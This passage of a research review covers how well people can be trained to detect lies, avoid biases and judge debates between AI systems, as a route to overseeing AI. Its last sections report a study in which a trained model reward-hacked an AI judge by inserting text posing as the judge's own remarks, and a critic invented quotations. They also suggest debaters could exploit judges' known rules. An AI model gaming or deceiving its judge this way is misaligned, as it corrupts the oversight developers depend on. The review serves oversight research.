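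Agents using the new method detected 66% of the mock passengers, compared with fewer than 5% for agents looking for suspicious signs. The University of Sussex reports the latter figure as 3%.

The 3% isn't comparable with the 48% of lies that untrained people catch in the laboratory, because they know that many of the statements there are false, while airport agents have to let nearly everyone through. If agents picked 3% of passengers at random, they would catch about 3% of the liars, so the result suggests that the suspicious signs were worthless rather than misleading. Agents could also catch about 66% of liars by stopping 66% of passengers at random. But Pacific Standard's *To Find Suspicious Travelers, Try Talking to Them* reports that agents using the new method stopped few people wrongly, so they must have become much better at telling liars from honest passengers.

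There are two reasons for caution. Ormerod and Dando market the method through a company, so they have an interest in its success. The mock passengers also travelled under false identities, which gave the agents a lot to test. A smuggler who travels under their own name and lies only about what is in their suitcase could answer most of the questions truthfully.

Pacific Standard describes the comparison agents as trained in the suspicious-signs method, so the trial compared training in what to look at with training in what to ask. It therefore doesn't show that questioning makes training unnecessary. The difference in results is far larger than any researchers have found between trained and untrained judges, which is strong evidence that the content of training matters.

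#### Better material for the judge

In the airport trial, the same agents asked the questions and made the decisions. In *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018) separated these tasks by giving transcripts of earlier interviews to new judges.

In the earlier study, 24 people committed a mock crime and 24 did four harmless tasks. The guilty participants could ask about the harmless tasks beforehand and then claimed to have done them. Contradictions usually aren't a good sign of lying, because liars repeat a prepared story while honest people misremember. The interviewers therefore made repetition difficult by asking about minor details, such as the number of chairs in a room, and timing the answers. A week later, they unexpectedly asked the same questions. The liars contradicted themselves more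 often than the honest participants and gave more evasive answers, such as "I don't remember".

| Judges | What they had | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The interviewers | One interview, in person | 54% |
| Readers without instructions | Transcripts of both interviews | About 75% |
| Readers told which cues to use | Transcripts of both interviews | 60% to over 90% |

The interviewers did no better than typical judges, even though they had asked the questions. Each had met the suspect only once, so none could compare answers from the two interviews. Readers who could compare the answers did about 20 points better without any instructions. Most seem to have noticed the contradictions and evasions for themselves.

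Instructions helped further when they pointed to the right cues. People who used contradictions and evasive answers together were the most accurate, and evasive answers were a better cue than contradictions. But the lowest accuracy with instructions, 60%, was below that of uninstructed readers, which suggests that a rule can do harm if it makes people ignore the best evidence. Police officers showed the same pattern as students.

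The figure of over 90% is probably too high for other interviews, because the researchers found these cues in the same interviews that the judges then read. The gain without instructions is more impressive, because nobody had told those readers what to look for.

Better questions don't always produce better evidence. When other researchers interviewed people three times in quick succession with the same supposedly unexpected questions, liars and honest people were about equally consistent. Verschuere and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of interviews that ask unexpected questions, make speakers think harder or encourage them to say more. Judges were right 60% of the time, or 55% after a correction for missing studies. Levine groups methods that add mental effort with other cue theories, because they still depend on liars behaving differently under strain. Asking a passenger something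 that anyone with their claimed job should know is less open to this objection, because a wrong answer is itself evidence.

### A rule is a very short course

Judges still need some training to use the detail rule, because someone has to teach it to them. A referee for Nature Human Behaviour took the rule's success as evidence that people can learn to do better than they would untrained. In the first experiment by Lob and colleagues, a few lines of instructions raised accuracy by eight points, about twice the average gain from a course. The meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues found no average effect for courses of up to 20 minutes, but the detail rule suggests that even shorter instruction can work if it teaches a good cue.

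This counts against long courses that teach many cues, but not against all long courses. The airport agents needed two weeks to learn their method, and a one-sentence instruction about what to look for couldn't have replaced that training, because asking good questions takes practice in a way that rating detail doesn't.

The results also support part of Levine's view. Eye contact was useless, and judges did best when they considered what speakers said and whether it fitted what those speakers should have known. But the detail rule worked with three different groups of speakers, which it should not have done if every cue depended on the individual speaker. All three groups, however, were describing what they had recently done on or around a campus. A cue can apparently be reliable for one kind of statement even if it is weak in general.

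Researchers still need to compare the detail rule with a longer course on the same statements. The rule's eight-point gain came from alibis, while the four-point average gain for courses came from many kinds of lies, most of which probably differed less from truths in detail. A course might have produced just as large a gain on the alibis.

The choice also depends on what the person judging can do. A customs officer can ask another question, but a juror usually has to rely on the answers that lawyers have obtained. Jurors may therefore benefit most from the training that lawyers receive.

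## Whether the gains last and carry over to new material

Many of the experiments described so far tested people soon after training, on material much like what they had practised. A customs officer or a debate judge has to use the training months later, on people and subjects it never covered. Psychologists call applying training to new material "transfer". Transfer is near when the new material closely resembles the training material, and far when it is very different.

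On delayed tests, the effects of some short courses in reasoning lasted two or three months and extended to kinds of problems the courses had not taught. There is much less evidence that people use such training in ordinary decisions, when nothing reminds them of it.

### How far a lesson has to travel

Psychologists have studied far transfer for a century without agreeing on whether it happens. Barnett and Ceci's *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) argues that they have often compared unlike things, because new material can differ from the training in nine ways. Three concern the lesson: whether it teaches a specific procedure or a general principle, how researchers measure improvement, and how much people have to remember without help. The other six concern the circumstances: the subject, the place, the time since training, the purpose, the social setting and the form of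 the task. A student might apply a rule in next month's maths exam but not think of it in a shop. Barnett and Ceci therefore consider it a mistake to look for a single average effect of far transfer.

Their scheme helps to show what AI developers would need from a debate judge. Developers can give judges feedback only on questions with known answers, so they have to train judges on those. They would then use the same judges on questions without known answers.

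| | In training | In use | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Questions that someone can check, such as what happened in a story | Questions that nobody can check, such as whether a new research result is sound | Far |
| Setting | An exercise, perhaps on the developer's own website | Real decisions, perhaps on the same website | Fairly near |
| Time | The day of the lesson | Weeks or months later | Depends on refresher courses |
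| Form of task | Read two opposing arguments and pick a winner | The same | Near |

Moving to a new subject is the main difficulty. It also removes feedback, so nobody could tell judges if their skill had stopped working. And the scheme doesn't account for an opponent who learns what the judge has been trained to notice, a problem most teachers don't have.

### Games that teach people about their own errors

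Debiasing training teaches people to avoid systematic errors of judgment. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared two forms of it, with funding from a US intelligence research agency. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned people to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video, and 243 people completed the session. Both the game and the video covered three errors, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe and to interpret other evidence in its favour.

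Players of the game searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions in which these errors were likely. After each level, the game explained the errors, showed players to what extent they had made them, and gave them practice questions with immediate feedback. The video explained the same errors with acted examples but gave viewers no practice.

Everyone took a test before the training, a different version straight after it, and a third version online eight weeks later. The table shows how much confirmation bias fell from its starting level, in standard deviations (d).

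| | Straight after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Game | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Game, forms of the bias it taught | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Game, forms it did not teach | 0.79 | 0.65 |

The game's effect had roughly halved after eight weeks but was still moderate. A second experiment tested 238 people on three other errors, and the game's overall effect fell from 1.74 to 1.16 over twelve weeks.

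These effects can't be compared with the much smaller ones, about 0.3, that courses in lie detection and critical thinking achieve. Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores and had no untrained group, so the effects include whatever people gain from taking a similar test again. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined randomized trials that compared trained students with a control group. The average effect was 0.26, with a margin of error from 0.14 to 0.39.

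Retesting can't explain why the game did better than the video, because both groups took the same tests. Straight after training, the video's viewers averaged 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising and naming the errors, while the game's players averaged 59. But the players made fewer of the errors themselves. Tests that only ask people to define a fallacy or spot it in an example may therefore be a poor guide for someone choosing a course for judges.

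The last two rows of the table are the evidence for transfer. The tests covered six forms of confirmation bias, and the game taught only three. Straight after the game, players improved about equally on the taught and untaught forms, which suggests they hadn't just learned a separate trick for each form. Eight weeks later, the gain was larger on the untaught forms, which would be odd even if the lesson transferred perfectly. Perhaps retesting alone improved scores more on those forms, but there was no untrained group to check this against. It was also obvious to players that they were being tested, so they had every reason to be on their guard.

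### An unannounced test

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave the same game to business students at HEC Paris and then tested them in a regular class without telling them it was a test. The students had to decide whether a motor-racing team should enter a race on a cold day. The prize money favoured racing. A chart of past engine failures seemed to show no clear link with temperature, but students who compared it with a second chart, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

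A student who wanted to race and looked only for support would miss the danger. Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race. Of the 182 who had played it, 58.8% did. This difference of 13.4 percentage points corresponds to an effect size of about 0.33, the same as the average for lie-detection training. (The paper describes the relative reduction as 29%, but these percentages give 19%.)

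The game was about corporate fraud and used short practice problems, whereas the case was about motor racing and required a single decision with written reasons. Different teachers ran the two, and nobody mentioned a connection. The lesson had carried over to a task that was very different in subject, setting and form, by Barnett and Ceci's scheme.

It is less clear how long the training's effect lasted. Most of the trained students had played the game no more than 11 days earlier, and 56.8% of them chose to race. Of the 57 who had played it 43 to 52 days earlier, 63.2% chose to race. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups. But the second group did only nine points better than the untrained students, and with so few people that gap could easily be due to chance.

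The students also chose their own training sessions, so the better ones might have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues checked this by adjusting for grades and other scores, and by looking only at students who played within three days of the case. In that smaller group, 48% of those who had already played chose to race, compared with 73% of those who hadn't, so a difference in ability probably doesn't explain the result.

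A more serious problem is that the study used only one case, in which the cautious choice was the right one. This is like testing lie detection using only lies. A course that just made students more cautious would have produced the same result. Sellier and colleagues considered this and found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that confidence didn't explain the effect.

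The students' written reasons don't show whether the game improved their reasoning or only made them more careful. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature, which was the best reason to withdraw. A second case, in which racing was the right choice, would have shown which effect the game had.

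### A rule about samples

The law of large numbers says that a large random sample is more likely than a small one to resemble the population it comes from. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested whether people who learn this rule apply it outside statistics. In one of their problems, an old man who has played two slot machines for years says which one pays better. A traveller plays both for a few minutes and decides that the old man is wrong. A good answer is that the old man has the larger sample.

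In the first experiment, 347 adults and high-school students received one of four kinds of instruction or none. One group read about the rule and watched the experimenter draw samples of coloured gumballs from a jar. A second read three everyday problems with worked answers. A third did both, which took about 25 minutes, and a fourth read only a one-sentence definition with a brief example. Everyone then explained their reasoning on 15 problems to which the rule applied.

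| Instruction | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Share of those answers that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Rule | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Rule and worked examples | 64% | 71% |

Multiplying the two percentages in a row gives the share of all answers that used statistics well. The full 25-minute lesson doubled that share, from 23% without instruction to 46%.

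The gains carried over to other subjects. The worked examples were all about things people can measure objectively, such as sports results, but people who studied them improved just as much on problems about lotteries and on personal judgments, such as which college someone would like. In a second experiment, with 166 students, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the examples. Students did no better on the kind of problem they had practised than on the others.

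Training did little to increase mistaken complaints about small samples, which were possible on seven problems. On four of these, it made little or no difference. On the other three, about 16% of trained people made the mistake, compared with 10% of untrained people. This looks like a slight increase in suspicion, but it is small compared with the gain in good answers.

These two experiments were an easy test of transfer in other respects, however. Fong and colleagues gave people the problems straight after the lesson, told them in the instructions that the law of large numbers might help, and avoided problems that almost nobody can solve without training.

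Their last experiment was much harder. They telephoned 193 men from an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan, some in the first week of the course and others, chosen at random, in the last. The caller claimed to be surveying students' opinions on sport. One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that he won the award in an exceptionally good year, and few players have two in a row.

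The share of students who gave a statistical explanation for the rookie's decline rose from 16% at the start of the course to 37% at the end. On a similar question about batting averages, it rose from 50% to 70%. The course made no difference on two other questions, and Fong and colleagues could not explain why. Many of the statistical answers were vague, and by the end of the course only about 14% of students gave a good statistical answer to the rookie question and about 35% to the batting question.

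This is good evidence that a course can influence how people think in a different setting, since none of the students suspected the survey had anything to do with statistics. It doesn't show how long the influence lasts, because the course was just ending.

### When lessons don't carry over

Other attempts to teach reasoning have been less successful. In controlled studies of critical-thinking instruction, Anita Heijltjes, Lara van Peppen and their colleagues found that students improved on the kinds of task they had practised but made little progress on new ones. These findings may conflict less with Fong's than they seem to, because all 15 of Fong's problems, though on different subjects, required the rule that people had just learned.

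Even years of training may not carry over. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which philosophers trained in logic were as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as other academics. In another study, doctors' opinions of a treatment, like patients', changed depending on whether they saw its survival rate or its death rate. But Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, found that graduate training in psychology and medicine had large effects on how students reasoned about everyday events. Both fields constantly require people to draw conclusions from uncertain evidence, so their students may get far more varied practice than a short course can offer.

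For *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) looked for experiments that measured bias at least two weeks after training to reduce cognitive biases. They found 12 suitable papers, 11 of them on games or videos. In only one did researchers measure people's behaviour in a realistic situation without their knowledge, which was the reviewers' requirement for a test of real transfer. They concluded that there isn't enough evidence that debiasing substantially improves real decisions.

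That conclusion reflects how little research exists. In most of the papers, games still reduced bias at the later test. In two of them, playing a game twice was no better than playing it once on a test straight afterwards, but it reduced one of the biases more after eight or twelve weeks. Researchers who test people only on the day of training may therefore underestimate the value of repeated practice.

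The larger review by Swaryandini and colleagues covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants, but every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and the researchers still consider it an open question whether the gains transfer beyond the classroom. In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, says that practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain what bias is. In the review's abstract, the researchers are more cautious and call for further research on which teaching methods work best. For now, the direct comparison between the game and the video is better evidence for Noetel's advice than the review is.

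Similarly, training against racial and other prejudices at work may make people more aware of bias but doesn't consistently make their decisions fairer, according to *What reduces implicit bias in high-stakes professional judgement?*, a report from CREST, a British centre for security research. The report draws on 38 studies in workplaces, courts, healthcare and education.

### What lie-detection experiments have tested

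Some lie-detection studies have tested people well after their training began. Twenty of the Canadian parole officers returned for a second day five weeks after the first, though that is a very small group. The airport trial is stronger evidence, since agents caught mock passengers over eight months. They used the method at work throughout, so the trial shows that people can keep up a skill they use regularly. It provides little evidence about whether people retain a skill they learn in a single course and rarely need.

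The agents also had to judge passengers they had never met. Some laboratory studies are much less demanding, such as Zuckerman's feedback experiment, which used a single videotape. A cue that suggests lying in one set of recordings can suggest honesty in another, so success on familiar speakers poorly predicts success on new ones.

Gains from training also don't always carry over to new kinds of lie. Matsumoto's trainees became more accurate at judging statements about a staged crime but not statements of opinion. The evidence for the detail rule comes mostly from alibis, so the rule may not work as well on a job applicant who exaggerates their experience.

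One experiment could test whether the gains last over time and carry over to new speakers and new kinds of statements. Researchers could train people on alibis from one group of speakers and test them a month later on insurance claims from another group. Some trainees would instead judge new alibis, or take the test on the first day, to show which change reduced the gains. An untrained group would judge the same statements in each condition.

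### What helps a lesson carry over

In Fong's first experiment, people who were given both an abstract rule and worked examples did better than people who were given only one of them, which suggests that teachers should combine the two. Practice on varied problems may also help. Sellier and colleagues suggest that their game worked on the racing case because it described errors in general terms and then had players practice on several kinds of problem. They didn't test this separately, and they say the feedback and the appeal of a game might also explain the result.

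People who have learned a rule must still notice when to use it. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, distinguishes students who don't realise that an earlier idea applies from students who realise it but can't apply it. Fong's data suggest that failing to notice was the larger problem. People used statistical reasoning in 75% of their answers about lotteries and other obviously random events, but in only 33% of their answers about personal judgments. When they did use it, they used it well in 63% of the answers about random events and 55% of those about personal judgments, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

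Debate could make it easier for judges to notice when a rule applies, because the opposing system can point it out. The judge then only has to check whether the objection is right. But a dishonest debater can raise the same objection where it doesn't apply, so judges also need practice in rejecting it.

Suppose developers want to teach judges the principle behind the rookie's decline, which is that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. It applies to the speed cameras in the earlier example if the city put them on the roads with the worst records. Part of a very bad year is bad luck, so accidents on those roads would probably have fallen anyway. An hour's lesson might go like this:

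1. The teacher rolls thirty dice, sets aside the sixes and rolls those again. Their average falls from 6 to about 3.5, although nobody has done anything to the dice. The teacher then states the rule.
2. The judges work through cases from very different subjects, such as the cameras, a patient who takes a remedy on the worst day of an illness, and a company that changes its software after an unusually bad month.
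3. The teacher shows them what these cases have in common. Someone picked out a case because its result was extreme, did something about it, and measured it again.
4. The judges read a mixture of sound and flawed arguments without being told which rule to use. In one sound argument, a city chose half of its worst roads at random for cameras, and accidents fell much further there than on the other half. The objection fails here, because luck should have affected both halves equally. After each answer, the judges find out whether the rule applied and why.

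A month later, the judges would decide ordinary debates on new subjects, and a few of these debates would depend on this principle. Judges who had spent the hour on a different lesson would decide the same debates. The honest side would raise the objection in some debates and the dishonest side would raise it wrongly in others, so judges couldn't do well by always accepting it.

Developers could also show half of each group an on-screen reminder: "Did someone choose this case because it was extreme?" If the trained judges did well only with the reminder, they would have remembered the rule but failed to notice when it applied, and the developers could keep the reminder. If the untrained judges did just as well with the reminder, the developers could skip the lesson.

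## How people judge AI debates, and what training could add

People usually judge a disputed answer more accurately after reading a debate about it between two AI systems. In two recent experiments the gain was about 7 to 10 percentage points, larger than the average gain from a course in lie detection or critical thinking. Nobody knows how much training would improve judges' accuracy further, and none of the experiments described here randomly assigned judges to training or no training. They still provide some indirect evidence, because some judges had practice, feedback or a tutorial, and one team examined why its judges went wrong.

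### Debates about stories the judge hasn't read

To test debate, researchers need questions that the debaters can answer better than the judge. Several teams have used difficult reading-comprehension questions about long stories. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns on such questions. The debates did not improve judges' accuracy, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) by Carro, Mester and colleagues.

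Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. They used people as debaters to stand in for future, more capable AI systems. The debaters could read the story and quote short passages from it, while the judge saw only the arguments and quotations. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

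These judges were unusually well prepared. The same 19 people served as debaters and judges, and 12 belonged to New York University's debate team. After every debate, they saw the correct answer and filled in a feedback form to help them learn from their mistakes. This feedback is more informative than ordinary outcome feedback, because a judge who has just read both sides can work out which argument was misleading. But their 84% accuracy is an average over months of debates, and there was no comparison group without feedback, so it doesn't show whether the feedback helped.

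Judges were wrong 16% of the time. In a third of these mistakes (about 5% of all judgments), the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. In 46% of the mistakes (about 7% of all judgments), the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

Judges could presumably learn not to stop too early, but the scoring already gave them a reason not to. They stated a probability for each answer, and their score was

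log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times they continued the debate).

A well-calibrated judge who is 80% sure can expect to lose 0.72 points through uncertainty, compared with 0.47 at 90%. Another round that raises certainty this much therefore saves about 0.25 points, five times the penalty for the round. If judges still stop early, changing the rules may be easier than training the judges. The software could require one more round whenever a judge changes sides.

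Stronger debaters could prevent the other large group of mistakes. Michael and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-4 as the debater and consultant, and found no difference between debate and consultancy. By 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had better results with AI debaters. Their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy on reading questions, as Rahman, Issaka and colleagues report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Greater skill had the opposite effect in Khan's consultancy experiments, where judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

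### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people have opinions, as they rarely do about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. Their judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges had to decide whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. They answered, discussed the claim with AI debaters or an AI consultant for three rounds, and answered again.

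Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven points. Consultancy barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The average for consultancy does not show how persuasive the consultants were, but readers can use the published results to calculate how often judges agreed with the consultant's assigned answer.

| | When the consultant was right | When the consultant was wrong |
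|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed before the consultation | 62% | 39% |
| Judge agreed after the consultation | 84% | 63% |

The consultants persuaded about as many judges when they were wrong as when they were right. The judges' sensitivity (d′) rose only from 0.58 to 0.67, while they became much more willing to accept whatever they heard. They showed a stronger truth bias than people do in most lie-detection experiments.

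Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 507 people. The questions were about scientific developments that most people know little about, such as printing human organs. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated in turns of at most 100 words.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate group. It did not improve among the 80 people in the consultancy group, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started below chance, so its 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit of debate. Two other groups also read debates and answered again before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%.

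Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to related questions. After reading a debate, 89 people judged a different statement on the same general topic, and 58.4% were right, compared with 50.6% for the debated statement beforehand. The 58.4% wasn't significantly better than chance, and the two percentages concern different statements. Even a reliable result would have shown only that people had learned something about the topic. Someone who learns from a debate that supersonic airliners once carried passengers can use that fact in the next question without having become better at judging arguments.

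### What preparation and practice the judges had

| Experiment | Judges | Preparation | Feedback on right answers | Judgments per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael | 19, mostly competitive debaters | Experience as debaters | After every debate | Several months of sessions |
| Rahman, debates | 51 | Guidelines and earlier consultancies | None described | 8.8 on average |
| Recchia, first experiment | 192 | Tutorial of about 18 minutes | None described | 4 |
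| Recchia, second experiment | 106 | Instructions and a short trial task | None described | 48 |
| Carro | 507 | Instructions only | None before judging | 1 |

Carro's experiment can't show learning, because each person judged only one debate. Rahman's judges had more practice, but all 68 did consultancies first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy in final accuracy may therefore come from better or more practised judges. The selected judges were only slightly more accurate before the debates than the full group had been before the consultancies, so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing what they read.

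Rahman's experiment was also too small to reveal modest learning. Comparing the first and second halves of the 448 debates would have a good chance of detecting an improvement only if it was about 12 points or more.

Recchia and colleagues came closest to testing trained judges. In their first experiment, people questioned an AI model about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. A tutorial taught everyone three ways to question it:

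1. Ask for specific facts before asking for help with the whole question.
2. Present each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, and restart the conversation in between.
3. Ask for the detailed reasoning behind an answer.

The researchers told the judges that the AI was right most of the time. Its initial answers were right on exactly three of the four questions each judge saw, so anyone who always accepted them would have scored 75%. Half the judges first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but their improvement from before to after the conversation was not significantly larger.

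Since everyone took the tutorial, its effect is unknown. But the trained judges did no better than if they had accepted the AI's initial answers, even though they spent about seven minutes on each question. An optional bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

Some judges caught the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which the AI's initial answer was wrong but the judge was right. In 40 of them, the judge had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. These habits can be taught, but they work best on an AI system that contradicts itself. Recchia and colleagues doubt that simply looking for contradictions would work against a competent deceiver or a system that is consistently mistaken.

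People had more time in the second experiment. Freelancers answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online after reading an AI system's answer. One group also received AI-written suggestions about what to check. The group with suggestions scored 73%, and the group without them scored 74%. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong.

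This experiment collected over 5,000 judgments in random order, enough to detect an improvement of three or four points between the first and second halves, but the main results give only averages over all 48 questions. Large gains from practice seem unlikely anyway, because judges who don't find out the right answers have little to learn from.

Results from a small comparison group are more hopeful. Ten people did the same research without seeing the AI's answer and averaged 73%, with individual scores ranging from 50% to 90%. The standard deviation was 12 points, twice what luck alone would produce. Among people who saw the AI's answer, it was only four to six points, no more than luck would produce. People apparently differ in how well they can investigate a question, but these differences largely disappear when everyone relies on the same AI answer. The group was very small, and the researchers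 didn't assign people to it at random. But if the pattern is real, it would help with finding and training superjudges, and it suggests testing candidates before they see the AI's answer.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment in which people with AI help did better than both unaided people and the AI alone. The participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. Developers could easily mistake that strategy for good judgment when choosing or training judges. The strategy will stop helping once the AI knows everything the judge knows.

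### Juries and voting

Developers could also combine the verdicts of several judges. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues tested this by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. They compared a simple majority vote with one that gave more weight to confident judges.

| Method | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|
| Single judges | 61.3% |
| Majority of three | 62.5% |
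| Three judges, weighted by confidence | 65.3% |

Carro and colleagues report that weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both figures are for votes, the first taken before the debate and the second after it, so most of the gain came from the debate. Weighted voting was about four percentage points more accurate than single judges, and simple majority voting was about one point more accurate. The difference between the two kinds of vote amounts to two of the 72 groups, so it could easily be luck.

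If three judges were each right 61.3% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 66.7% of the time. The actual majority did worse, which suggests that the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

In another part of the experiment, small groups discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes, which didn't improve their accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Results from panels of AI judges suggest that discussion can lead a judge who is right to give in to a wrong majority. In panels of three copies of the same model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while one who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one only 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, where minority judges gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28% of the time.

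If every juror takes the same course, they may become more alike in which errors they catch and which they miss. Training could then raise each juror's accuracy while reducing the benefit of voting. Developers could avoid some of this similarity by giving jurors different courses.

Otherwise, voting should increase the benefit of training. If a course raised each judge's accuracy by four points, from 61.3% to 65.3%, the accuracy of a majority vote among three independent judges would rise by more than five points, from 66.7% to 72.2%.

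Developers can also use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to use. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts of judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% of those verdicts were right, but almost three quarters of all verdicts were discarded. Training could make this method less reliable by inflating confidence. Even ineffective lie-detection courses made people more confident, and in Carro's experiment consultancy raised average confidence from 57% to 73% without improving accuracy. Researchers should therefore check whether confident judges are still right as often after a course.

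### Debaters that adapt to the judge

In all these experiments, the judges assessed people or AI systems that had not been trained on the judges' verdicts. If developers use debate to train AI systems, the systems will have thousands of chances to learn what convinces judges. A weakness in judging would then matter much more than its effect on an ordinary test suggests.

Suppose a judge is right in 80% of ordinary debates but in only 10% of debates where the dishonest side uses a certain trick. If the trick appears in 2% of debates, the judge's average accuracy is 78.6%. Training that eliminated this weakness would raise the average by only 1.4 points, and an experimenter might dismiss it as useless. But a debater that had learned to use the trick every time would reduce an untrained judge's accuracy to 10%, while the trained judge's would stay at 80%.

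Tests can also overstate how much a course helps judges, because debaters can switch to errors the course didn't cover. Experiments on deception have shown that rewriting lies to fit a rule people use to judge honesty can reduce those people's accuracy to chance. An AI debater could easily exploit the rule that detailed accounts are more likely to be true, because it can add details to any story. To measure the value of training, developers need to test trained judges against debaters that have learned to persuade those same judges.

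None of the experiments described here did this with human judges, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did it with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one AI model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the judge's errors. The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to check the judge.

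When the judge saw only the proposed solution, its verdicts became steadily less related to the truth as training went on. The trained model learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's own written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an automatic answer checker replaced the judge. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling as training continued. This stability would be valuable to developers who don't know the right answers,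 because they wouldn't know when to stop training.

Adding a rebuttal helped when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With only a critic, this judge was easier to exploit than the normal one. When the model could also reply to the criticism, it reached almost the same accuracy as under the normal judge with only a critic. In early trials with the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference. If the same is true of people, rebuttals would be most useful on questions that judges can't work out for themselves, and training might matter less there than a good reply from the honest side.

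The critic could mislead the judge too. Without a word limit, it learned to write at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer criticism. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge accepted them. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

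Other results from the same project suggest that better judges would help. The researchers rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned very slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. A capable, honest debater is of limited use if the judge doesn't respond to good arguments, and improving the debater may not fix that.

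In this experiment, persuasive tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because the judge makes the same kinds of error whatever the question. That possibility is worrying for human judges, whose biases also appear across many subjects. But people can notice that something odd is happening and tell the developers, whereas the AI judge never changed.

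### How training compares with the alternatives

| Change | Effect on judges' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skilled human debate instead of consultancy (Michael) | +10 points |
| Reading an AI debate (Rahman and Carro) | +7 to +10 points |
| Honest debaters that miss nothing important (Michael's mistakes) | Up to +7 points |
| Judges who never stop too early (Michael's mistakes) | Up to +5 points |
| Weighted vote of three instead of one judge (Carro) | +4 points |
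| Majority of three instead of one judge (Carro) | +1 point |
| Discussion among judges (Carro) | −1 point |

The two figures based on Michael's mistakes are upper limits, because some judges would have been wrong anyway. The experiments also used different questions and judges, so small differences between the rows mean little.

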